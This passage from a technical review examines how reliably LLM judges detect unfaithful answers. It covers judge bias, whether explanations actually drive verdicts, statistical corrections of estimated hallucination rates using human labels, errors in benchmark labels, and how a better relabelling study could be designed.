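*Task Matters* (2025) used GPT-4o to grade answers in cases where the context and the model's knowledge could conflict. GPT-4o's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between people. The paper suggests that the problem may be worse in stronger models, but its evidence is about how GPT-5.2 answers questions when the context contradicts its knowledge, not how it judges answers. The GPT-5 results are more direct evidence on judging, and they suggest the opposite.

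A source document also differs from a short reference answer because it can explain an unfamiliar fact. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to faithfulness filtering. Nine models turned short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some lists were true, some contained altered facts and some contained invented names. One altered list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but a model wrote 1620, which is the correct date but unfaithful to the list.

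Two judges rated the same sentences for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Kimi K3 rated sentences based on altered facts 0.049 points lower than those based on true facts, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rated them 0.177 points lower. Someone using only DeepSeek's ratings could have concluded that the models that wrote the sentences were noticeably less faithful to false sources.

Human ratings of 648 sentences show that Kimi was also biased. Its ratings were 0.35 points higher than the human ones for true facts but only 0.16 points higher for altered ones. This 0.19-point difference is nearly four times the effect that Kimi's ratings had shown in the models. A filter with this bias would wrongly accept slightly more answers when the source is true.

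However, the judges' knowledge may not explain this bias. Neither judge could reliably tell true facts from altered ones, and neither was harsher than people on the sentences it believed to be altered. The facts were obscure, so a judge would often have had no knowledge that conflicted with the source. Telling DeepSeek which facts were altered raised its scores by 0.148 points and made it agree less with people.

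These studies suggest that a judge's own knowledge causes serious errors when the source contradicts something well known, and much smaller ones when the subject is obscure. An operator can test for this by changing a few well-known facts in both a source and its answers, then checking whether the judge still accepts the answers.

### Explanations that justify a verdict

An operator may read a judge's explanation to check its verdict, or give the explanation to the generator as advice for revision. Both uses assume that the reasons in the explanation led to the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this assumption with five small open models. In most of their experiments, a judge compared two paraphrases of the same summary, both written by the same language model. One was labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older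 extraction method. The researchers then swapped or removed the labels without changing the texts.

When judges were shown false labels and then the true ones, they changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. The texts were equivalent, so random guessing might have changed about half of the verdicts. Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped. Both prompts require the verdict before the explanation, so the model explains a choice it has already written.

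A third, evidence-first prompt reverses the order: the judge writes notes with quotations from the texts, scores each summary from the notes alone, and then gives a verdict. This reduced the share of changed verdicts to between 5% and 22%. It also made judges less sensitive to style. Padding one summary with redundant text raised the share of verdicts in its favour by 4 to 11 percentage points with the plain prompt, but by at most 2 points with the evidence-first prompt.

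The judges' explanations also changed when their verdicts stayed the same, but the size of this effect is doubtful. The paper reports a distance between explanations of about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By its formula, this would make them close to opposites, which is unlikely when both explain the same choice. The changes in the verdicts are easier to interpret, although the paper gives no confidence intervals. The judges were also choosing the better summary, not deciding whether a single answer was faithful.

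Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether judges reached their correct verdicts by the right criterion. Counting only the verdicts that passed this check reduced accuracy by about 20 points across the benchmark, though judges generally cited the right criterion when they compared answers for faithfulness. Citing the right criterion shows that an explanation was relevant, but not that it led to the verdict. A filter's prompt should therefore have the judge give its evidence before its verdict, as the excerpt prompt from Jacovi and colleagues does. The prompt should also not reveal which model wrote the answer.

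### Why judged error rates can mislead

Systematic errors also distort any estimate of how often a system hallucinates. Godbole and Jia found that judges with similar accuracy could misestimate the same systems' error rates in opposite directions. On summaries of media interviews, all five judges had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%. The two GPT models and the largest MiniCheck model underestimated every system's error rate, while the two smaller MiniCheck models overestimated it.

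The errors were larger for whole summaries than for single claims. At worst, GPT-4-turbo underestimated a system's share of unsupported claims by 12.9 percentage points, and its share of summaries with at least one such claim by 29.8 points. On RAGTruth, the judges generally overestimated these shares. Results on one dataset therefore don't show whether a judge will overestimate or underestimate on another.

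Two judges with similar accuracy can also flag different claims. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%, but on five of the 14 datasets, the two agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. A developer who studied only one judge's flags would get a skewed picture of the system's mistakes.

Rankings of systems were somewhat more reliable. On average, GPT-4-turbo was wrong about 26% of pairs of systems and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B about 20%. These judges either reported a significant difference that the human labels didn't show or missed one that the labels did show. They never reversed a significant difference.

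### Correcting an estimated rate

A small set of human labels can correct the overall rate. Let

- a be the share of answers that the judge accepts,
- s be the share of faithful answers that it accepts,
- f be its false acceptance rate, and
- b be the true share of faithful answers, which is unknown.

The judge accepts some faithful answers and some unfaithful ones, so

a = b × s + (1 − b) × f

Solving for b gives

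b = (a − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate s and f from answers that both people and the judge have assessed. Suppose a judge accepts 8,000 of 10,000 answers, and people label a random 200 of them. They find 150 faithful answers, of which the judge accepted 141, so s is 0.94. It also accepted 20 of the 50 unfaithful answers, so f is 0.40. The corrected share is

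b = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.94 − 0.40) = 0.74

The judge's 80% was therefore about six points too high. The 95% interval around the corrected figure runs from about 66% to 83%, and almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. Having the judge check 100,000 answers instead of 10,000 would shrink the margin only from 8.5 to 8.4 points. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point in general terms and adds that a small difference between s and f magnifies every source of uncertainty. For a judge as lenient as those in the programming study, with s at 0.96 and f at 0.75, dividing by the difference would multiply the sampling errors by almost five.

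A different correction avoids this division. In its simplest form, it adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts to the judge's acceptance rate. People accepted 150 of the 200 labelled answers and the judge accepted 161, so the correction is −11/200, or −5.5 points. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimated share of faithful answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
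| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 80% | 79% to 81% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 75% | 69% to 81% |
| Correction with s and f | 74% | 66% to 83% |
| Correction with the average difference | 74.5% | 69% to 80% |

The judge's own estimate has the narrowest interval but is the least accurate. In this example, the correction with s and f is less precise than using the human labels alone, but it has the advantage of being reusable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that s and f can be applied to a new generator without new labels, provided their values stay the same. PPI++, a more refined version of the average-difference method, generally needs new labels for each generator. Both methods allow a change of judge without new labels if the new judge assesses the existing labelled answers.

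*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to adjust a target. If an operator requires at least 90% of answers to be faithful, this judge should accept at least 88.6% of them (0.40 + 0.54 × 0.90). The operator would still need a margin for uncertainty in s and f.

Reusing the error rates is risky, because they can differ between generators. Godbole and Jia tested this with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on RAGTruth. They calibrated the judge on labelled claims from one generator and estimated the error rates of the other five, then repeated this with each generator in turn. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points:

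| Task | No correction | Correction with s and f | Threshold set to match the labelled error rate | Threshold set for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries, recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Prose from structured data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The correction with s and f made the estimates worse on three of the four tasks. It performed worst when the labels came from GPT-3.5, the generator with the fewest errors. On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the average error rose from 4.5 to 65.6 points because there were too few unsupported claims to estimate f. Choosing the threshold at which the judge's error rate matched the error rate in the labels worked better on every task, but this needs a judge with an adjustable score. The threshold with the best balanced accuracy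 gave worse estimates than no correction, so an operator might need one threshold for measuring the system and another for filtering its answers.

The correction worked much better in the programming study, where Jain and colleagues had labels for more generators. They used five labelled generators to jointly estimate the error rates of all 14 judges and the quality of all 14 generators. Their estimate of a generator's share of valid feedback was wrong by at most 1.2%, compared with 2.8% for the panel with a four-vote veto. This method also assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same across generators, but it depends less on any one generator. All these corrections assume that the human labels are right.

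Even a perfect correction of the overall rate wouldn't improve the filter's decisions. In the example with 10,000 answers, the correction implies that about 1,040 of the 8,000 accepted answers are unfaithful and about 440 of the 2,000 rejected answers are faithful, but it can't identify which ones because it uses only totals. Better decisions require information about individual answers, such as the judge's score or a feature that often misleads the judge. For instance, the filter could send accepted answers that closely copy the source to a second check for changed numbers and names, and review rejected answers that combine distant passages.

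## Whether the judge or the human label is wrong

Every score in the earlier sections is calculated as if the human label were correct. If a judge withholds an answer that annotators called faithful, that counts as a false rejection, even if the annotators missed an error. Several research teams have reread the disputed items and found many wrong labels and many items that careful readers could label either way. Judges are therefore probably better than their scores suggest, but it is hard to say how much better, because most of the people who reread the items could see the judges' reasons.

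### Rereading disputed items

In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo, Han and colleagues took 1,749 statements with their source documents from 14 benchmarks, 11 of them part of LLM-AggreFact. About half the statements were labeled "supported". Four LLMs judged every statement, and at least one disagreed with the label on about 40% of them. A smaller model then screened the dissenting LLMs' reasoning for gaps and bad logic. Two of the paper's authors read each of the 344 statements that remained.

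| Finding | Statements | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| The statement was ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| The LLM was wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

The LLM was right in 63% of these disputes, excluding the ambiguous statements. But the screening had already dropped about 350 other disputes because the reasoning looked weak, and their original labels stood without anyone rereading them. The wrong labels found this way amount to about one in six of all the disputes. Almost half of the LLM's 68 errors came from overlooking a detail, such as the word "youngest" in "youngest son".

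Seo and colleagues warn that the 6.7% figure doesn't describe the original benchmarks. Before the test, they had an LLM remove statements that nobody could check out of context, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept," which cut about 42% of the examples. They also didn't read the 1,400 or so statements outside the 344, so they would have missed any label error that all four LLMs shared.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous statements raised the macro-F1 of all nine ranked models by 8 to 13 points and changed their order. MiniCheck-7B fell from second place to fifth, behind o1 and two other general-purpose models it had beaten before. Seo and colleagues conclude that bad labels can distort rankings.

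The new ranking may also be biased. A wrong label could be found only if one of the four LLMs disagreed with it, so the corrections favour models that tend to disagree with the same labels as those LLMs. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the ranking, but o1 is closely related to one of them, o3-mini. MiniCheck's disagreements with the labels were rechecked only when one of the four LLMs had also disagreed.

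An earlier study, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), also used several LLMs to flag doubtful labels in four datasets. It estimated that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong, and found that LLMs performed up to 15% better when judged against corrected labels. The more confident the LLMs were in a different label, the more likely the original was to be wrong.

### Statements that careful readers dispute

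Ambiguous statements outnumbered wrong labels in the study by Seo and colleagues. On the first reading, the two readers agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 statements. The researchers sorted the ambiguous ones into four main kinds:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | What the source contains | What the statement claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 38% | An article about a fashion photographer called Richardson | Terry Richardson is a famous photographer |
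| Linguistic | 30% | A betting company says its tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant" | The company apologised |
| Knowledge | 20% | A table of a language's consonants, with a phonetic symbol | The language has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10% | An average weight of 197.9 pounds | The average is around 198 pounds |

A written rule could settle some of these cases. Few people would object to a rule that lets "around 198" stand for 197.9. A rule on whether readers may use outside knowledge would settle the case of the Spanish ñ, because the claim follows only for someone who knows what the symbol means. The apology is harder, since two people who follow the same rule could still read the company's words differently.

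Without a rule for ambiguous statements, a judge's verdict on them depends heavily on its prompt. According to the published percentages, o1 accepted about 86% of them with a plain prompt and about 60% after seeing nine worked examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell from 56% to 39%. A score on these statements therefore mostly measures whether the judge and the annotators happened to apply the same standard.

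Seo and colleagues also scored the models on the ambiguous statements alone, using the original labels. o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4%, below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently. A simpler explanation is that this set included only statements whose labels an LLM had disagreed with, so a similar LLM was bound to score badly.

Some benchmarks give doubtful cases a separate label. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) introduces a benchmark of summaries with a class for statements that a reader can verify only with outside knowledge. LLM judges without access to such knowledge struggled to find the unfaithful statements that depended on it. *FaithBench* has two extra labels, "benign" for additions that the passage doesn't support but a reader would accept, for example because they are common knowledge, and "questionable" for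 cases on which readers differ.

A measured hallucination rate depends on which of these labels count as hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on FaithBench is 49% if only clear, unwanted hallucinations count, and 84% if benign and questionable ones count too. Its rank among ten models then drops from fourth to seventh. A filter that enforces faithfulness as defined here would have to withhold the benign additions, even if readers might welcome them.

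### Two models against one label

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where two LLM judges agree with each other but disagree with the original label. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked summaries from two older datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each model gave a reason for its verdict and quoted the first unsupported words it found. Two adjudicators then relabelled summaries on which the models and the original label did not all agree.

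| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in the dataset | 235 | 1,600 |
| Summaries with any disagreement | 41 | 242 |
| Of these, relabelled | 41 | 100 |
| Both models against the original label | 21 | 63 |
| Adjudicators sided with the models | 15 (71%) | 55 (87%) |

These percentages are high, but the design favours the models. The adjudicators were the paper's first and last authors. They saw the original label and both models' reasons and quotations, and relied on their own idea of what a hallucination is. If they still disagreed after a discussion, the decision went to a majority vote among five labels: the original, the two models' and the two adjudicators'. When the models agree with each other and the adjudicators are split, the models' label always wins by three votes to two. This can have decided only a few cases, since the adjudicators agreed on 83% to 88% of the summaries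 before any discussion.

The adjudicators agreed with the models more often when the models reported a hallucination than when they found none. In 44 of the 84 cases, the models reported a hallucination in a summary labeled as having none, and the adjudicators agreed with the models in 43. In the other 40, the models found nothing wrong with a summary labeled unfaithful, and the adjudicators agreed with the models in 27.

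One explanation is that missed errors are easy to confirm once someone points to the exact words. Another is that a specific claim of error is persuasive, and nobody argued against it. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasons can influence adjudicators. The size of this influence is unknown because nobody relabelled the same summaries without seeing the reasons.

After the relabelling, Gemini's measured accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT's from 86.0% to 90.2%. The gains on SummEval were smaller, at 2 to 4 points, and are partly extrapolated, because the adjudicators reviewed only the first 100 of the 242 disputed summaries and the researchers assumed that the other 142 would turn out the same way. The researchers also kept every label that both models had agreed with, so where the label and both models were wrong, the models' verdicts still count as correct.

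### Errors hidden in labels for whole summaries

Annotators may miss errors because they judge a summary by their overall impression of it. A summary is unfaithful, by the usual definition, if even one sentence is unsupported. *Averaging Bias* tests whether annotators apply that rule or accept summaries that are mostly supported.

The benchmarks have one human label per summary and none for individual sentences, so the researchers had five open-weight LLMs judge each sentence. They computed two scores for each summary. The strict score is 0 if any sentence fails, and the average score is the share of sentences that pass.

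On two of four benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average score than with the strict one for all five LLMs. For the most accurate LLM, the correlations were 0.24 for the average score and 0.19 for the strict score on one of these benchmarks, and 0.47 and 0.39 on the other. On the remaining two benchmarks, the average score correlated better for three of the five LLMs.

Mistakes by the LLMs could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm can reduce a strict score to 0 but changes an average only slightly. To check this, an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the LLMs' verdicts. According to the paper's proof, the LLMs' error rates were too low for such mistakes to explain the result.

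A different objection applies to HaluEval, the benchmark with the clearest result. An LLM instructed to hallucinate wrote its hallucinated summaries, so the labels mostly show how each summary was produced. They are weak evidence of how people read summaries.

The manual review gives more direct evidence. It covered summaries labelled "faithful" in which each of the five LLMs had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. An annotator reread the sentences that all five LLMs had flagged in up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark, and found 61 of 78 unfaithful.

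If annotators do average faithfulness across a summary's sentences, rankings based on their labels favor judges that do the same. When a judge withholds a summary because of one unfaithful sentence, the rankings count that as a false rejection, while a more careless judge that accepts the summary scores higher because it agrees with the annotators.

The relabelling of RAGTruth also found many missed errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* describes 3,540 newly marked passages in responses from that corpus. About 25% contain wrong numbers or faulty logic, and another 8% add the model's own knowledge. But 39% generalise beyond the source and 18% present an inference as a fact, and a judge that allows reasonable inferences could accept some of these. More than half of the new marks may therefore reflect a stricter labelling rule as much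 as more careful reading by the annotators.

### What a perfect judge would score

Label errors affect even a perfect judge's score. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are faithful and a perfect judge releases only those 800. If annotators mislabel 7% of the faithful answers and 7% of the unfaithful ones, they call 56 faithful answers unfaithful and 14 unfaithful answers faithful.

| | Annotators say faithful | Annotators say unfaithful | Total |
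|---|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 744 | 56 | 800 |
| Judge withholds | 14 | 186 | 200 |
| Total | 758 | 242 | 1,000 |

The judge's apparent precision is 744/800, or 93%. Its apparent recall is 744/758, or 98.2%, and its F1 is 0.955. It also appears to catch only 186 of 242 unfaithful answers, or 77%, though it has caught every answer that is actually unfaithful. This gap grows as unfaithful answers become rarer. If 950 of the 1,000 answers were faithful, the same judge would appear to catch only 41% of the unfaithful ones, because most answers labeled "unfaithful" would be faithful.

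If the errors all go in one direction, they produce a different picture. The table shows the perfect judge's results on the 1,000 answers when 70 labels are wrong:

| Wrong labels | Apparent precision | Apparent recall | Unfaithful answers apparently caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% of each kind | 93.0% | 98.2% | 77% |
| 70 unfaithful answers labelled faithful | 100% | 92.0% | 100% |
| 70 faithful answers labelled unfaithful | 91.3% | 100% | 74% |

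A perfect judge looks too strict when annotators miss errors, and too lenient when they object to things the source supports. Relabelling studies have found both kinds of mistake. Atasoy and colleagues, *Averaging Bias* and the work on RAGTruth found mostly missed errors. In the study by Seo and colleagues, the number of statements labelled unsupported fell from about 870 to 693 and the number labelled supported rose slightly, so many of the doubtful labels had been too harsh. An operator therefore can't assume that correcting the labels would make a strict judge look better.

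Random label errors compress the differences between judges without changing their order. With 7% of labels flipped at random, a judge with a true accuracy of a has an apparent accuracy of

0.93 × a + 0.07 × (1 − a) = 0.07 + 0.86 × a

Two judges 10 points apart would therefore appear 8.6 points apart. Systematic errors in the labels can change which judge scores higher. A judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the annotators would score 100%, while a perfect judge would score 93%.

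Wrong labels at this rate can't account for most of the judges' recorded errors. In the FACTS comparison, GPT-5 with the second prompt disagreed with the human ratings on 91 of 320 responses. If 7% of the ratings were wrong, about 22 responses would be mislabeled, and at least 69 of the disagreements would still be the judge's mistakes. Ambiguous responses could account for some of those 69, but the rates Seo and colleagues found come from different data.

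### Label noise added on purpose

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects on a new benchmark, TRIVIA+, which has 3,224 answers to questions with supplied texts of up to 94,000 characters. Individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so the researchers collected several votes. In the first round, two people labelled each sentence, or four or six if the first two disagreed. For the remaining two thirds of the data, the researchers dropped the least reliable annotators and used three per answer. An answer was labelled unfaithful if any sentence in it was unfaithful.

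The researchers then scored the same judges against deliberately worse labels. Two sets used real votes by annotators that the majority had overruled. In the third, they flipped labels at random. The fourth came from an LLM, which agreed with the human labels only 75% of the time. The table gives F1 with hallucinations as the positive class:

| Test labels | Judge with a plain prompt | Judge with three examples |
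|---|---|---|
| Majority of several annotators | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| 15% changed, using overruled votes from selected annotators | 0.680 | 0.682 |
| 15% changed, using overruled votes drawn at random | 0.651 | 0.636 |
| 15% flipped at random | 0.609 | 0.613 |
| Labels from an LLM | not given | 0.929 |

Random flips did the most damage. The researchers think this is probably because random flips mostly fall on easy answers, which the judge gets right. Annotators make their mistakes on hard answers, where the judge is often wrong too, so a wrong label lowers the judge's score in some cases and raises it in others.

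The last row shows a risk of using one LLM to test another. The judge appeared nearly perfect because it agreed with the LLM that wrote the labels, but its F1 against the human labels was 0.692.

Chen and colleagues also compared different kinds of detector on TRIVIA+. The plain judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt, had the highest F1, though its lead over the version with three examples was negligible. A smaller model trained on the benchmark reached an F1 of 0.663. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, the trained model scored higher than the plain judge, 0.671 to 0.617.

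The plain judge, used as a filter on TRIVIA+, would raise precision from about 65% to 88% but withhold about 29% of the faithful answers. With faithful answers as the positive class, its F1 would be about 0.78, compared with 0.79 for releasing every answer. The judge did worse on sources longer than 5,000 characters, where its F1 for hallucinations was 0.62. Long sources are also hard for annotators, so label errors may explain part of that drop.

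### Benchmarks made of hard cases

The choice of test items can lower a judge's score even if every label is right. *FaithBench* reports balanced accuracies between 45% and 58% for twelve detectors, which is close to guessing. But it uses only passages whose summaries five popular detectors had disagreed on, to avoid spending annotators' time on obvious cases.

Selecting answers on which judges disagree lowers the judges' measured accuracy. Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They disagree on 18% of answers, and exactly one of them is right each time. On a benchmark made only of those answers, their average accuracy would be 50%, however accurate they are on ordinary ones. FaithBench is slightly less extreme because it kept whole groups of ten summaries if at least seven had caused disagreement. Several detectors that had no part in the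 selection also scored between 50% and 58%, so the items are hard in general. FaithBench warns that its rankings hold only for such items.

The human annotators also found these summaries hard. In the first round, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, but it rose considerably after they discussed their differences. Later work on the same benchmark mentions that some labels are simply wrong.

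*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduced FaithJudge, a method that shows a judge how people have labelled other answers based on the same source. Each FaithBench article has summaries by ten models. To judge one summary, the LLM receives the other nine, with the passages that annotators marked, the labels they chose and the corresponding parts of the article.

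On the clear-cut summaries, the best judge without examples was o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, with a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. Given the nine annotated summaries as examples, it reached 84.0%, catching 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries and accepting 176 of 203 faithful ones. When the test also included the benign and questionable summaries and counted them as unfaithful, balanced accuracy rose from 65.2% without examples to 77.6% with them. The judge accepted 50 of the 84 benign summaries and 29 of the 67 questionable ones, so even with examples it did not judge either kind consistently.

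With more examples, the judge caught more hallucinations but also made slightly more false rejections. It may have improved partly by learning where a given article tends to mislead models and partly by learning what the annotators objected to. Learning the annotators' objections makes the judge agree with them more, even when they are wrong.

FaithJudge suits a leaderboard that tests new models on the same articles. An operator whose users bring new documents has no annotated answers about those documents to show the judge. Annotated examples from other sources also help, though less. In tests by Seo and colleagues, nine such examples raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 83.3% to 87.3%.

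### When two F1 scores can be compared

Belikova and Rykov argue that a score reflects both the judge and the benchmark. Scores from different benchmarks are directly comparable only if the benchmarks are similar enough in six respects: what counts as a hallucination, the unit being labeled, the set of labels, how the judge's output is converted to a label, the metric, and the mix of items.

On FaithBench, a judge's measured accuracy depends on how the human labels are combined and which summaries are counted. The original paper used each summary's worst label, counting benign summaries as faithful and questionable ones as hallucinated. Tamber and colleagues used the most severe label that a majority of annotators supported, and excluded benign and questionable summaries. With nearly the same prompt, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56.3% in the original paper and 62.5% in Tamber and colleagues'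 paper.

The unit of scoring can make an even larger difference. Belikova and Rykov scored one prediction of where a hallucination lies against labels for characters, words, entities and sentences, and the scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00. Judges also differ in how their output is turned into a label. On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 for the detectors that give scores, but the prompted judges gave only a yes or no, so there was no threshold to choose.

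Benchmark items differ in how their errors arose. Some benchmarks collect errors that models make in ordinary use, some set up conditions that provoke errors, and others have a model or a person insert them. The trained detector in the TRIVIA+ study had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's inserted errors, but less than 0.7 on natural ones. The inserted errors in that study formed a visibly separate cluster, so a detector can learn to recognise the insertion method instead of checking the source.

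F1 also depends on the base rate, the share of answers that are faithful. With faithful answers as the positive class, o3-mini with FaithJudge has an F1 of 0.78 on FaithBench's clear-cut summaries, about the same as the plain judge on TRIVIA+. Only a third of these FaithBench summaries are faithful, so releasing all of them gives an F1 of 0.51, and the filter is a large improvement. On TRIVIA+, an F1 of 0.78 is no better than having no filter. In a system whose answers are 80% faithful, it would be clearly worse than the 0.89 from releasing every answer.

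*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the problem by running 16 detectors on 17 datasets with the same prompts, models and metrics, which makes their scores comparable. But GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, so a detector could score higher by making the same mistakes as that model, as the judge did with the LLM labels on TRIVIA+.

### What would settle the dispute

A better test would use a random sample of ordinary answers, including those where the judge and the original label agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss errors they share. If the true error rate is about 7%, a sample of 400 answers would estimate it to within about 2.5 percentage points. Raters would see neither the original label nor any model's verdict.

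Before anyone starts labelling, the researchers would also need a written rule for the known points of dispute, such as whether a reader may use common knowledge or round numbers, and whether a mild generalisation counts as unsupported. Raters should have an "unclear" option for cases the rule can't settle, and the researchers should report those cases separately. Raters should label every sentence, and the researchers should then apply the strict rule themselves, so that the result doesn't depend on anyone's overall impression of the answer.

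Using several raters per answer would help, but perhaps less than hoped. If each rater were right 77% of the time, like the annotators of TRIVIA+, and their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 87% of the time and a majority of five 92%. Even five raters would leave about as many wrong labels as the study is trying to detect. The study would need more careful raters, or a way to help them find errors in long texts.

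Judges could provide that help, but they might also persuade the raters. To limit this risk, researchers could highlight the sentences a judge flagged along with some random ones, and leave out the judge's reasons. A second group of raters could label the same answers with the reasons shown. The difference between the two groups' labels would show how much of the 71% and 87% in the study by Atasoy and colleagues came from persuasion.

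The researchers could then score the original labels and the judges against the new labels in the same way. If a judge matches the new labels more often than the original labels do, the judge was the better annotator for that kind of answer.
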